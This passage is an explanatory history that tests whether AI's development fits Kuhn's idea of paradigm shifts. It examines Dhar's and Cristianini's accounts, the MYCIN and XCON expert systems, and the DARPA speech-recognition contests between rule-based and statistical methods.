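# Does the history of AI show a sequence of paradigm shifts?

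## What a paradigm shift is, and how to test for one in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing in which researchers build machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as diagnosing an illness, following speech or playing chess. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the name for a 1956 workshop. Researchers have since taken several very different approaches, which popular histories usually present as a series of revolutions. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. Later programs won at games by calculating enormous numbers of possibilities. In the 2010s, researchers turned to neural networks, which they train on examples instead of programming step by step. Systems such as ChatGPT followed in the 2020s. They write text and often combine several older methods. Writers commonly call each of these changes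 a "paradigm shift", a phrase from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn.

People use this story to predict AI's future. Someone who believes that AI advances by revolutions will expect something to replace today's language models, and may bet a career or a research budget on it, while someone who thinks that methods mostly accumulate will look for the next useful combination. Judging between these views requires a more precise idea of a paradigm shift than the everyday one. Even specialists use the term loosely. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports interviews with researchers who work on human language. The interviewers left the term undefined, and the researchers often meant something different by it than Kuhn did.

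### Kuhn's account

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argued against the view that science grows by steadily adding facts. Most of the time, he thought, scientists do "normal science", in which a research community works on puzzles while agreeing on its basic theory, its instruments and what a good result looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares them to people doing a crossword, who expect to have a fair chance of finishing and think success depends mainly on their own ability.

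The agreement depends on exemplars, which are concrete achievements that students work through and then imitate. Ptolemy's computations of the planets' positions and Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance both served as exemplars. An exemplar gives a community new puzzles of a similar kind, a way to approach them, and a standard for judging solutions.

Some puzzles resist solution, and Kuhn called the worst of these anomalies. He observed that scientists ignore them or explain them away if they can, whereas the philosopher Karl Popper held that one reproducible contrary result was enough to reject a theory. Anomalies become a serious problem when they accumulate in areas that affect everyday work, for example by casting doubt on equipment that everyone uses. If confidence fails widely, the community is in crisis and rival proposals appear. A revolution occurs if the community settles on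 one proposal and rebuilds its practice around it. Normal science then resumes under the new paradigm.

Choosing between rival paradigms is hard because their supporters disagree about what counts as a good answer. Kuhn called this incommensurability, a term from geometry, where no unit of length measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly. For example, Newton's gravity acted at a distance, with no mechanism to carry it. Many seventeenth-century readers thought this a serious defect, since Descartes had at least proposed vortices that pushed the planets round. Once Newton's theory had won, physicists stopped minding, and when Coulomb's law of electrical attraction also came without a mechanism, they counted its likeness to Newton's law in its favour. The meanings of words can change too. "Mass" can be converted into energy in Einstein's physics but not in Newton's.

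Paradigms can still be compared. Kuhn thought that scientists on both sides want accuracy, consistency, wide scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for further work. They disagree about how to apply these virtues and how much weight each deserves, so the debate is circular. Kuhn wrote, "Each group uses its own paradigm to argue in that paradigm's defence." The winners also usually give something up, which philosophers call "Kuhn-loss". The Newtonians, for example, gave up a mechanism for gravity. But a new paradigm must keep most of the old one's power to solve problems, or nobody would have reason to adopt it.

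### Too many meanings

Kuhn's book used "paradigm" in many senses. Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, a sympathetic reader, took up the problem at a colloquium in London in 1965, and in *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970) she complained of Kuhn's "multiple definitions". She counted at least 21 and sorted them into three groups: sociological, metaphysical and "construct", as Okunauskas (2015) recounts in *Thomo S. Kuhno mokslo paradigmų klasifikacija pagal Margaret Masterman interpretaciją*. (Kuhn remembered the figure as 22.) She preferred the construct, a made thing that scientists use to solve puzzles and that can be used before any theory exists. That sense fits AI rather well, since its researchers often have a working program long before they can say why it works.

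Kuhn largely accepted the complaint. In a 1969 postscript, he separated two uses of "paradigm". One was the whole constellation of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares, which he proposed calling a "disciplinary matrix". The other was the exemplar, which he thought was the deeper of the two. He continued to regret the confusion, and Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, quotes him admitting that he had begun with models and ended up using the word for "the whole bloody tradition".

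The postscript contains three other changes that matter for AI. First, Kuhn now said that a paradigm governs a group of practitioners and only indirectly a subject, so a historian has to find the group first. The group may have about a hundred members, and a revolution may involve fewer than twenty-five people and not seem revolutionary to outsiders. Second, he now described crisis as the "usual prelude" to a revolution, not a requirement. Third, he allowed that a crisis can start outside a field, as when specialists elsewhere develop an instrument such as the electron microscope and it upsets the field. In AI, faster chips or the internet could have the same effect.

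### Five technical terms

In AI, a rule is an if-then statement that a person writes for a machine to follow, such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis." Search means computing the consequences of many possible choices and picking the best, as a chess program does when it works through its possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those.

A feature is a measurable property of the input that a program uses to make a decision. For a spam filter, it might be the number of exclamation marks in a message. Either a person chooses the feature or the program derives it from data. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, a little at a time, so that its answers on a set of examples become less wrong. In a neural network, those numbers are the strengths of the connections between layers of simple units. Deep learning means training neural networks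 with many layers.

A benchmark fixes a task, its data and the way of scoring, so that anyone can compare methods on it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, says researchers like benchmarks because a score removes the ambiguity of human judgement.

### Dhar's four paradigms

In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Vasant Dhar (2023) tells the history of AI in Kuhn's terms. He counts four paradigms and attributes each change to a bottleneck. The paper appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals, in 2024.

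Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were the dominant approach in AI from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s. Getting reliable knowledge out of the specialists could take years, and rules that made sense individually produced errors when there were many of them. Machine learning followed, as databases and then the internet supplied examples from which programs could learn the relationships themselves. But people still had to prepare the features, for example by turning a liver scan into entries such as "inflammation" or "large spots on the liver". Deep learning removed much of that labour, because the early layers of a network learn to respond to lines and curves in the raw image and later layers to windows or street signs. Dhar calls the fourth paradigm "general intelligence". By this he means models that engineers train on an enormous, barely sorted body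 of text and images without a particular task in mind, and that people can then use for many tasks.

Dhar's account is clear but much looser than Kuhn's. He uses "paradigm" in "a generic sense", for theories and methods that a community accepts as a guide to inquiry, and he allows an old paradigm to continue beside its successor. The looseness matters because a bottleneck only makes work slow or expensive, while a crisis is a loss of confidence among the people doing the work. A field can have a bottleneck for decades without a crisis. The last two paradigms are also hard to tell apart, since *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* gives the deep neural network as the exemplar of both. In Kuhn's narrower sense, they look like one paradigm that gained much more data and many more uses.

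Dhar also leaves out game playing. He writes that search programs for games dominated the first generation of AI research, in the late 1950s and 1960s, and that game playing is still an active line of work, but he sets it aside because he considers it mostly optimisation on well-specified problems. That may be right, but a method that once dominated and never went away is the hardest kind to fit into a sequence in which each method replaces the last, and a history that omits it will make the field look more orderly than it was.

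Others count the paradigms differently. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, finds three: symbolic AI (the manipulation of explicit symbols by formal rules), classical statistical learning, and deep learning. He also describes the statistical and neural approaches as developing alongside each other, so his three paradigms don't form a simple sequence.

### Cristianini's change of success stories

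Nello Cristianini, a computer scientist now at the University of Bath, has stayed closer to Kuhn's idea of exemplars. In *AI Communications*, Cristianini (2014) describes a paradigm shift as a scientific community replacing one set of assumptions and values with another. Members seldom state these outright, but convey them through the success stories they tell, from which newcomers learn what sort of question is worth asking and what sort of answer is acceptable. He argues that a change of stories accompanies a change of goals, methods and expectations. To examine the most recent transition, towards data-driven methods centred on machine learning, he analysed the contents of the longest-running conference series in AI.

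Cristianini's *Are We There Yet?* credits statistical methods with recommendation systems, search engines, spam filters and machine translation, among others. In a later book chapter, he holds that a recommender system, which finds patterns in behaviour to suggest what somebody may want, now represents AI better than a theorem prover, a program that derives logical proofs. His *Toward Ever More Clever Machines* (2025) dates the adoption of the data-driven approach to the late 1990s. According to his *Shortcuts to artificial intelligence* (AIhub, 2020), researchers adopted it through a series of small design decisions, made to get round problems that were too complicated or too expensive to solve. These decisions subtly reframed some of their original goals.

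This is better evidence of a shift in Kuhn's sense than a list of bottlenecks, because it concerns what one community admired. But conference papers show only what people sent to that conference, so they omit any group that left to found its own meeting or was never welcome. Neural-network researchers had had their own conference since 1987. According to a history column in Communications of the ACM, the turn towards probability in AI did not at first come from neural networks, and until recently people were more likely to call the revived networks "machine learning" than "AI". So a historian who follows the label "AI" and one who follows the neural-network researchers could honestly report different revolutions.

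This exercise predates both men's work. The *Introduction* to a discussion of "Kuhnian paradigms in AI", written when software houses were turning out simple expert systems, uses that routine production as an easy example of normal science. It also questions whether Kuhn's theory applies to AI, which may be a branch of engineering rather than a science. It suggests that a similar social description might fit engineers, since they form communities too. That seems reasonable for the social half of Kuhn's theory, but less so for his idea of crisis, because an engineer can drop a sound method merely because a cheaper one has come along.

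### The five tests

Five questions from Kuhn distinguish a paradigm shift from the arrival of a new tool. They apply to a particular community, such as speech recognition researchers, and the answers can differ between communities.

**Did one approach dominate the field?** A paradigm has to exist before it can be replaced. If several schools were competing and one succeeded, Kuhn described that as a field maturing. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes early AI as a "protoscience" of this kind. The evidence for dominance is what conferences accepted, what students learned and what funders paid for.

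**Did a crisis drive the change?** In a crisis, people using the old method are troubled by its failures at the time. Histories that the winning side wrote afterwards are weak evidence of this, because any superseded method looks doomed in hindsight. Often the likelier explanation for the change is that hardware or data made an alternative practical while the old method was still improving. Kuhn thought revolutions without a crisis were possible but rare, so the absence of a crisis weakens the case for a paradigm shift but doesn't rule it out.

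**Did the standard of success change?** Benchmarks make this the most awkward of the five tests. Two methods run on the same benchmark are easy to compare, whereas in Kuhn's revolutions comparison is hard. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) treats a community's re-ranking of its approaches under a fixed standard as normal science, and counts only a change in what the community asks and how it reads its results as a revolution. AI has some candidates for such a change. Nguyen points out that researchers could trace the operations of a symbolic system precisely, and that those in statistical learning wanted mathematical guarantees about performance on new data. Deep-learning researchers have mostly settled for good performance alone. Dhar concedes that deep learning is far better at perception but worse at explanation.

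The test for **displacement** is whether researchers stopped trying to improve the old approach, even if banks or hospitals go on running its programs for decades. Kuhn suggested checking whether the literature that scientists cite has shifted. He thought two paradigms could share a mature field peacefully, but only rarely. If the old specialists kept their journals, students and grants, "replacement" is too strong a word.

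**What carried over from the old paradigm?** Some carry-over is normal, because Kuhn expected a new paradigm to keep most of its predecessor's ability to solve problems. If researchers keep the old test data and the old list of unsolved problems but abandon the method, the change can still be a revolution. If they keep the method as a working part, as when a new program runs the old search procedure with a neural network to guide it, they have added to the old approach, and expertise in search is still useful.

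## Expert systems: MYCIN, XCON and hand-written rules

Expert systems are the earliest of the eight cases, and most accounts treat them as the clearest example of a method that dominated AI and then collapsed. Two programs, MYCIN and XCON, made their reputation. MYCIN, built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating bacterial infections but never went into routine use. XCON, also called R1, worked out how to assemble computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, which began using it regularly in 1980 and kept expanding it for years.

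MYCIN and XCON both combined a set of separate if-then rules with a general program, called an inference engine, that decided which rule to apply next. In principle, people could extend either system by adding rules without changing the engine. The Stanford team took the medical rules out of MYCIN and reused the engine for other subjects under the name EMYCIN.

### How MYCIN reasoned

One of MYCIN's rules runs roughly as follows. If the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that the organism is *Bacteroides*, a kind of gut bacterium.

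MYCIN worked backwards from a hypothesis. To identify the organism responsible, the program looked up every rule whose "then" part concerned the organism's identity and treated the "if" parts of those rules as new questions. If one question was how the organism had entered the body, the program looked for rules about the route of entry, and so on. When no rule could settle a question, the program asked the doctor, who typed a reply at a terminal. In the session recorded in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* (June 1978), the opening instructions explain how to qualify an uncertain answer.

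Working backwards kept the questions relevant, since each one helped test a current hypothesis. It also made the program's advice easy to explain, because a doctor who wondered about a question or a conclusion could see the rules behind it. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) listed the ability to explain its advice among the system's main features, along with how easily infectious-disease experts could correct its knowledge.

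Most of the rules gave only partial support to their conclusions, so the engine had to try every rule relevant to a hypothesis and combine the results. Edward Shortliffe, who developed MYCIN as his doctoral project, spent months reading statistics and the philosophy of science to find a principled way to do this. He settled on certainty factors, numbers that run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN calculated the certainty of a rule's conclusion by multiplying the rule's own certainty factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. If the doctor is only 0.8 sure that the organism entered through the gut, and sure of the other conditions, the rule above supports *Bacteroides* with a certainty of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

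When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, the combined certainty is *a* + *b*(1 − *a*). Suppose the first rule gives 0.6 and the second gives 0.5. The first rule falls 0.4 short of full certainty, and the second adds half of that, so the total is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. A third rule with certainty 0.5 would raise it to 0.9. The order of the rules makes no difference, and the total never exceeds 1.

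The formula is sound only if the rules are independent. If two rules respond to the same finding, such as a fever that the doctor has reported in two ways, the formula counts it twice. The numbers were also experts' judgements of how strongly a finding counted, not measured frequencies. According to Dhar, such difficulties led researchers to develop graphical models, which use probability theory to keep track of what depends on what.

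### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with human specialists. An earlier study on blood infections had produced good results for MYCIN, but it was not blinded, and the experts had disagreed about the best treatment for each patient.

For the new study, a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, from the records of a county hospital. The causes included viruses, bacteria, tuberculosis and a fungus. The team ran MYCIN on a written summary of each case and gave the same summaries to five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a hospital doctor in training) and a medical student. All eight could use reference books and take as long as they liked. The treatment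 the hospital had given served as a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then rated the hundred prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and nobody told them that one prescriber was a computer program.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause, out of 10 |
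|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| The hospital's own doctors | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 65% of its ratings acceptable, but the best of the specialists was only two ratings behind. The team's significance test rejected the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, which is unsurprising in a group that included a student. It doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialists. Ten cases is also a small number, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists on hard cases. It also prescribed fewer drugs than the hospital's doctors, who gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, though one or none would have been enough in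 six of those.

The judges often disagreed. In one case, four of them chose penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. Since there was often no agreed right answer, the main standard of success was the approval of other experts, whereas later benchmarks used fixed answer keys. The evaluation also left out part of a doctor's work, because somebody had already examined each patient and written up the findings.

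MYCIN's prescriptions were good enough for a trial in a hospital, so something other than poor advice kept it out of use. Shortliffe and colleagues wrote in 1976 that it ran only in a research setting and needed more evaluation before routine use. Three years later, Yu and colleagues still wanted studies in a clinical environment. They listed as open questions whether practising physicians would accept the program, whether it would improve patients' care, what it would cost and what its legal implications were. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the expert-system boom with the present one, adds that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. Even a perfect diagnostic program would have saved a doctor little time, and with MYCIN the doctor had to type in the case first.

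### XCON at Digital

Digital's problem was better suited to a program. The company let customers choose their own combination of processors, disks, cables and other parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Staff called technical editors checked that each order was complete and its parts would work together, then drew up assembly instructions. Digital had tried several times to automate this work with ordinary programs and failed.

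In *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, McDermott writes that he and a colleague from Carnegie Mellon University visited Digital in December 1978 and offered to build a prototype within a few months. They started with one model, the VAX-11/780. McDermott later thought this was lucky, because Digital's older PDP-11 line had over ten times as many components, and the company would probably never have adopted a program for it.

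XCON worked forwards from the order, keeping a description of it in working memory. On each cycle, the program compared every rule with that memory, picked one whose conditions were satisfied and carried out its actions, which changed the memory and made other rules applicable. If one satisfied rule was a more specialised version of another, the program used the specialised one. A typical rule, much shortened, reads: if the current task is to put modules into a cabinet, the next module is a certain kind of terminal interface with no panel space yet, and there are enough free slots of the right type, then check for panel space.

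McDermott had expected XCON to propose an arrangement, test it and undo it if it was wrong, but the program never had to go back. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each, and the rules contained enough knowledge to choose a correct one every time. McDermott's *R1* (1980) presents this as the main difference from earlier expert systems, which explored several hypotheses before accepting one. Chess programs, by contrast, rely heavily on search. XCON did need search for one task its developers added later, fitting the cabinets into a customer's room.

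McDermott's April 1979 prototype had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but by September it had about 750 rules, so the special situations took about twice as many rules as the basic task. Digital then tested the program on its 50 most recent orders, with six experts checking the results. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them were at a finer level of detail than the human editors worked at.

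The program had more trouble in regular use. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although people at Digital had expected it to get at least 90% right by then. The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong component descriptions, wrong rules, missing rules, data entry errors, and cases in which the program had been right. The first three were faults in the system itself, and they affected roughly a quarter of all orders. McDermott attributed them to the program having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

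Some of the missing knowledge was about Digital's own practices. XCON added any parts that an order lacked, which was one of the main reasons for building it. But factories assembled what they could of an incomplete order and asked the customer about the rest, so the program's diagrams were useless for the 20% or so of orders that were incomplete. The developers had to make XCON configure these orders a second time, without the extra parts.

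### What it saved and what it cost

Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON saved $25 million a year, while a University of Auckland course text gives Digital's own figure as about $40 million a year in the cost of mistakes avoided. The system had cost many millions to develop. These estimates are hard to check because they depend on what would have gone wrong without XCON. Digital also had an interest in the story, since its machines had been the standard equipment of AI laboratories in the 1970s and XCON gave it a reputation as a leading user of AI.

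The company's papers are more precise about maintenance. Digital planned a group of 12 people to maintain the program in its first year, and each programmer needed about three months to become proficient in its language. Polit, a Digital employee writing in the middle of the boom, says in *R1 And Beyond* that the group took about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over maintenance. By then XCON had about 1,000 rules, and it later reached 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system. Digital eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, mainly to train people to support such programs.

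By 1987, XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. That is about a dozen changes every working day, each of which might affect rules that somebody else had written. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. In response, Digital began writing XCON's successor in a new rule language, RIME.

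Much of this burden came from changes in the products, which would have happened whatever method Digital used. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) reports that some products at the telephone company AT&T changed almost as fast as Digital's. AT&T's system, PROSE, also used handwritten knowledge, but mostly as descriptions of the products and their legal combinations. The software checked new descriptions for contradictions with the old ones, much as a compiler catches errors in a program. With a little help, engineers could read and correct the descriptions. The team credited this approach with making PROSE much easier to maintain, which suggests that the trouble at Digital came partly from having thousands of loosely organised rules, and not only from writing knowledge by hand.

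### The bottleneck and brittleness

The developers called the work of getting an expert's knowledge into a program "knowledge engineering". According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum coined the term by adapting Donald Michie's phrase "epistemological engineering". The difficulty of doing this work quickly and completely enough is called the knowledge engineering bottleneck. XCON is a good example. Digital's experts could not list what they knew in advance. They supplied it when they saw the program make a mistake and could say what it should have done, and one correction usually revealed several related rules. They swore that they had told McDermott everything about two parts of the task, so he wrote those parts as ordinary fixed procedures. They had left things out, and he later had to replace the procedures with rules.

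Piecemeal additions also made the rule base hard to follow. When McDermott and three colleagues rewrote XCON in 1980, they cut it from about 750 rules to about 500, although the new version did slightly more. They removed about 150 rules by finding duplicates, simpler strategies and general rules that could replace several special ones. The rewrite took about four person-months, more than the original prototype had taken, and McDermott expected further rewrites.

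Brittleness means that a system fails abruptly at the edge of its knowledge. A human specialist facing an unfamiliar problem can usually fall back on common sense, or at least recognise that the problem is unfamiliar, but a rule base has only its rules. MYCIN's rules concerned infections, so it would look for an infection in any patient a doctor described. The Cyc project tried to fix this within the same tradition, by writing down common-sense knowledge by hand for many programs to share.

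In Kuhn's terms, these were anomalies, and the people doing the work complained about them at the time. Soloway and colleagues still found XCON's performance satisfactory. Digital responded by improving XCON's rules, as one would expect in normal science. The wider loss of confidence in expert systems had other causes as well.

### The market collapses

Senator cites a common estimate that companies invested about $1 billion in expert systems in 1985 alone. They mainly paid for consultants to build the systems, "shells" (inference engines without any rules in them), and specialised computers. Firms such as Symbolics sold workstations that were particularly fast at running Lisp, the programming language used in most AI research. The boom was over by the end of the decade, and AI entered its second "AI winter" after one in the 1970s. This period of reduced funding and interest lasted until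 the mid-1990s.

The makers of specialised computers failed for commercial reasons. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers, and the specialised machines could not keep up. The makers' failure is weak evidence about the merits of rules, which ran well on ordinary computers. XCON had little need for Lisp. In 1980, the Lisp version took about 15 minutes of processor time per order on a VAX, and McDermott expected a version in Bliss, a conventional systems language, to take about a minute and a half.

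The technical and commercial causes are harder to separate for expert system shells. Most of the cost of an expert system was in collecting the knowledge, and a shell came without any. Customers wanted a finished system for their own industry, but the vendors were selling only the cheap part. None of the four best-known firms (Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp) still exists. They failed commercially, but the knowledge engineering bottleneck was an underlying cause.

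Other causes were technical. Expert systems did not learn, handled uncertain information badly, and were expensive to keep up to date. Some problems would have hurt almost any new software. Many projects automated a task that took up little of anyone's day, or were not connected to the databases that large companies relied on. Senator also blames the researchers for claiming too much. That seems fair, though someone would still have had to write the rules for a more modest product.

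Paper titles suggest that researchers lost interest in expert systems well before companies did, though titles are a crude measure. The main American AI conference had 19 applications in its "Expert Systems" category in 1983, but by the early 1990s the phrase had disappeared from the titles of its papers. At a sister conference that accepted only systems already in use, "expert" appeared in 8 of 21 titles in 1991 and still in 4 of 18 in 1996.

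Some of the researchers took up case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by finding and adapting the solution to a similar old one. This approach dominated the 1990 conference. Others turned to machine learning, one of the methods that later displaced hand-written rules. At first they did so partly to build knowledge bases automatically, and the 1987 conference put machine learning and "knowledge acquisition" in the same group of papers.

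The standard of success changed largely because of pressure from outside the field. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson argue that American government funders, frustrated by the lack of measurable progress, pushed AI towards benchmarks in the late 1980s. Predictive accuracy then counted for more than the kind of explanation MYCIN could give. If Koch and Peterson are also right that AI was still a field of competing schools, expert systems dominated commercial AI in the 1980s more completely than they ever dominated research. The next case, speech recognition, shows the change in standards in a field where rules competed directly with statistics.

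### Where the rules went

Organisations still use rules in 2026, although they seldom call them AI. Senator describes how Oracle and other database vendors built rule processing into their products, where it became one technique among many. Banks use rules to block suspicious payments, insurers to decide which claims need a human check, and governments to work out taxes and benefits. Many of these organisations run their rules on rule engines such as the open-source Drools, which separates the rules from the program that applies them, as MYCIN did. Rules suit this work because the policy is usually written down, which removes most of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. An auditor can also see which rule produced a decision, and the rules can be changed on the date a new law takes effect.

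Hospitals never adopted MYCIN, but they now have prescribing software that warns of allergies and dangerous drug combinations, much as MYCIN checked its own recommendations for contraindications. Many also code patients' records with SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of clinical terms with formal definitions written in the same family of languages as AT&T's product descriptions. Clinicians and terminology specialists write these definitions by hand, and software uses them to infer, for example, that bacterial pneumonia is a kind of infectious disease. Manufacturers still sell complicated equipment through configurators that do what XCON did, and their staff still have to update the rules when the products change.

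## Speech recognition: rules against statistics in the DARPA contests

Expert systems rarely competed directly with programs that learned from data, but rule-based speech recognisers did. From 1987, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, had rival teams' programs transcribe recordings and counted the words they got wrong. Some teams had written rules based on what phoneticians know about speech, while others had estimated probabilities from recorded examples. The statistical programs made fewer errors, and Carnegie Mellon University, which had entered a program with hand-written rules, soon adopted statistical methods.

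### Pierce's letter and the first DARPA programme

In 1969, John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in an acoustics journal. In the abstract, which IEEE (2021) reprints, he wrote that the field had glamour and money but that general-purpose recognition "seems far away". In the letter, he compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. He complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, so nobody learned anything definite from them.

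Pierce also argued on scientific grounds that people don't hear every word distinctly but guess much of what was said from their knowledge of the language and the subject. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. Pierce concluded that a machine that could type whatever anybody said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English. According to Furui's *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), the letter led Bell Labs to stop its work on speech recognition for several years.

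DARPA nevertheless began a five-year programme in 1971. It wanted a system that could handle connected speech from many speakers, on a restricted subject with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met the targets in 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misinterpreted about 5% of the sentences read by five speakers. A rival system from the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) understood only about half of its test sentences.

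Harpy's developers combined its grammar, pronunciation dictionary and rules for how neighbouring words run together into a single network of about 15,000 states. Every path through the network was a sentence the program could accept, and each state had a template of the sound to expect there. Harpy compared incoming speech with the templates along many paths at once, and limited the computation by dropping any path whose score fell too far behind the best one so far. This method, called beam search, can discard the right answer if a sentence starts badly. When two paths reached the same state at the same moment, Harpy kept only the better one. This shortcut could also miss the best path overall, but Carnegie Mellon researchers note in DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop, that in practice the results were close to the best possible and the shortcut saved a lot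 of computation.

Harpy could not recognise a sentence outside its network, however clearly somebody spoke it. Although Harpy had met the targets, DARPA stopped funding speech recognition for about ten years.

### How a hidden Markov model works

A hidden Markov model treats a word as a chain of states that produce sounds. For the word "up", the chain could have one state for the vowel and another for the "p", though real systems usually split each speech sound into several states. At every step, the model produces a sound and then either stays in the same state or moves to the next. It has one set of probabilities for the moves and another for the sounds each state produces. The states are "hidden" because the program receives only the sounds and has to infer which state probably produced each one.

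In BBN's system, a step lasted a hundredth of a second. The program measured the mixture of frequencies in each step and replaced it with the closest of 256 stored patterns, so that speech became a string of labels. Suppose that the string is 17, 17, 52, and that the model of "up" has these probabilities:

| State | Produces 17 | Produces 52 | Stays | Moves on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
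| "p" | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The model has to start in the vowel and finish in the "p", which leaves two possible paths. If the vowel lasts for two steps, the probability is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00405. If it lasts for only one, the probability is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.00018. Adding them gives 0.00423, which measures how well "up" fits the sound. The program does the same for other words. A slow speaker causes little trouble, because the model can stay longer in each state.

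A training program sets these probabilities, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It starts with rough values, works out which states probably produced each part of the recordings, re-estimates the probabilities from the result, and repeats. It needs a record of the words spoken, but not of where each sound begins. Schwartz, Barry and colleagues (1989), in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Sources for Continuous Speech Recognition*, BBN's final report to DARPA, point out that this greatly reduced the work of preparing data.

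The program multiplies each word's score for fitting the sound by the word's prior probability, meaning how likely the word was before anyone heard the sound. Suppose a naval officer says something that fits "sheep" with a score of 0.5 and "ship" with a score of 0.2. In questions about a fleet, the prior probability of "ship" might be 0.3 and that of "sheep" 0.1. Then "ship" scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and "sheep" scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the program chooses "ship", even though "sheep" fits the sound better.

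This is a crude version of the guessing that Pierce thought required intelligence. The prior can come from a list of permitted word pairs or from counts of which words follow which in a large body of text. By the late 1980s, IBM was using about 250 million words of text for these counts. The prior had a large effect on accuracy. In early 1987, BBN's system got 89.9% of words right with a list of permitted pairs, and 65% when any word could follow any other.

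### The contests of 1987 and 1988

DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s. It tested systems on sentences that a naval officer might use to query a database about ships, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon entered a system that relied on phonetic knowledge. It labelled stretches of sound as vowels, stops, fricatives and so on, used the vowels to locate syllables, and looked for words that fitted. More than 150 hand-written rules added variant pronunciations to the dictionary. One allowed the "i" in "Columbia" to shrink to a "y". The researchers also set a normal range of durations for each sound, such as 3 to 30 milliseconds for the burst of a "b", and the program penalised words whose sounds were too long or too short.

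BBN entered BYBLOS, which used hidden Markov models. According to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, BYBLOS won narrowly in 1987, to everyone's surprise. DARPA invited five more teams the following year, and the statistical approach won decisively.

The first contest, in March 1987, used different tests for different kinds of system. David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards chose two sets of 100 sentences. One set came from ten speakers and was for systems designed to understand any speaker, as Carnegie Mellon's was. The other came from four speakers and was for systems like BYBLOS, which BBN had trained on about half an hour of speech from each of them. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that a system made two to three times as many errors with new speakers as with a speaker it had trained on thoroughly. A narrow win for BBN under these conditions would therefore be very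 weak evidence about whether rules or statistics worked better.

The later results are much stronger evidence. In October 1987, BYBLOS got 7.5% of words wrong with the list of permitted pairs and 32% without it. By May 1988, on new sentences from twelve speakers, the error rates were 3.4% and 16.2%.

Carnegie Mellon's next system, SPHINX, also used hidden Markov models, and it had to recognise speakers whose voices it had not been trained on. Lee (1990), in *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system*, reports that it got 94% of words right with a grammar about as restrictive as BBN's list of pairs, and 71% with almost no grammar. A refined version reached 96% and 82%, according to Lee, Hon and colleagues (1989), in *The SPHINX speech recognition system*. LDC's *CMU SPHINX Tests* lists the March 1987 contest as the source of some of the early test sentences. Carnegie Mellon was now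 doing well on the same task without relying on the rules it had written or on knowing the speaker's voice.

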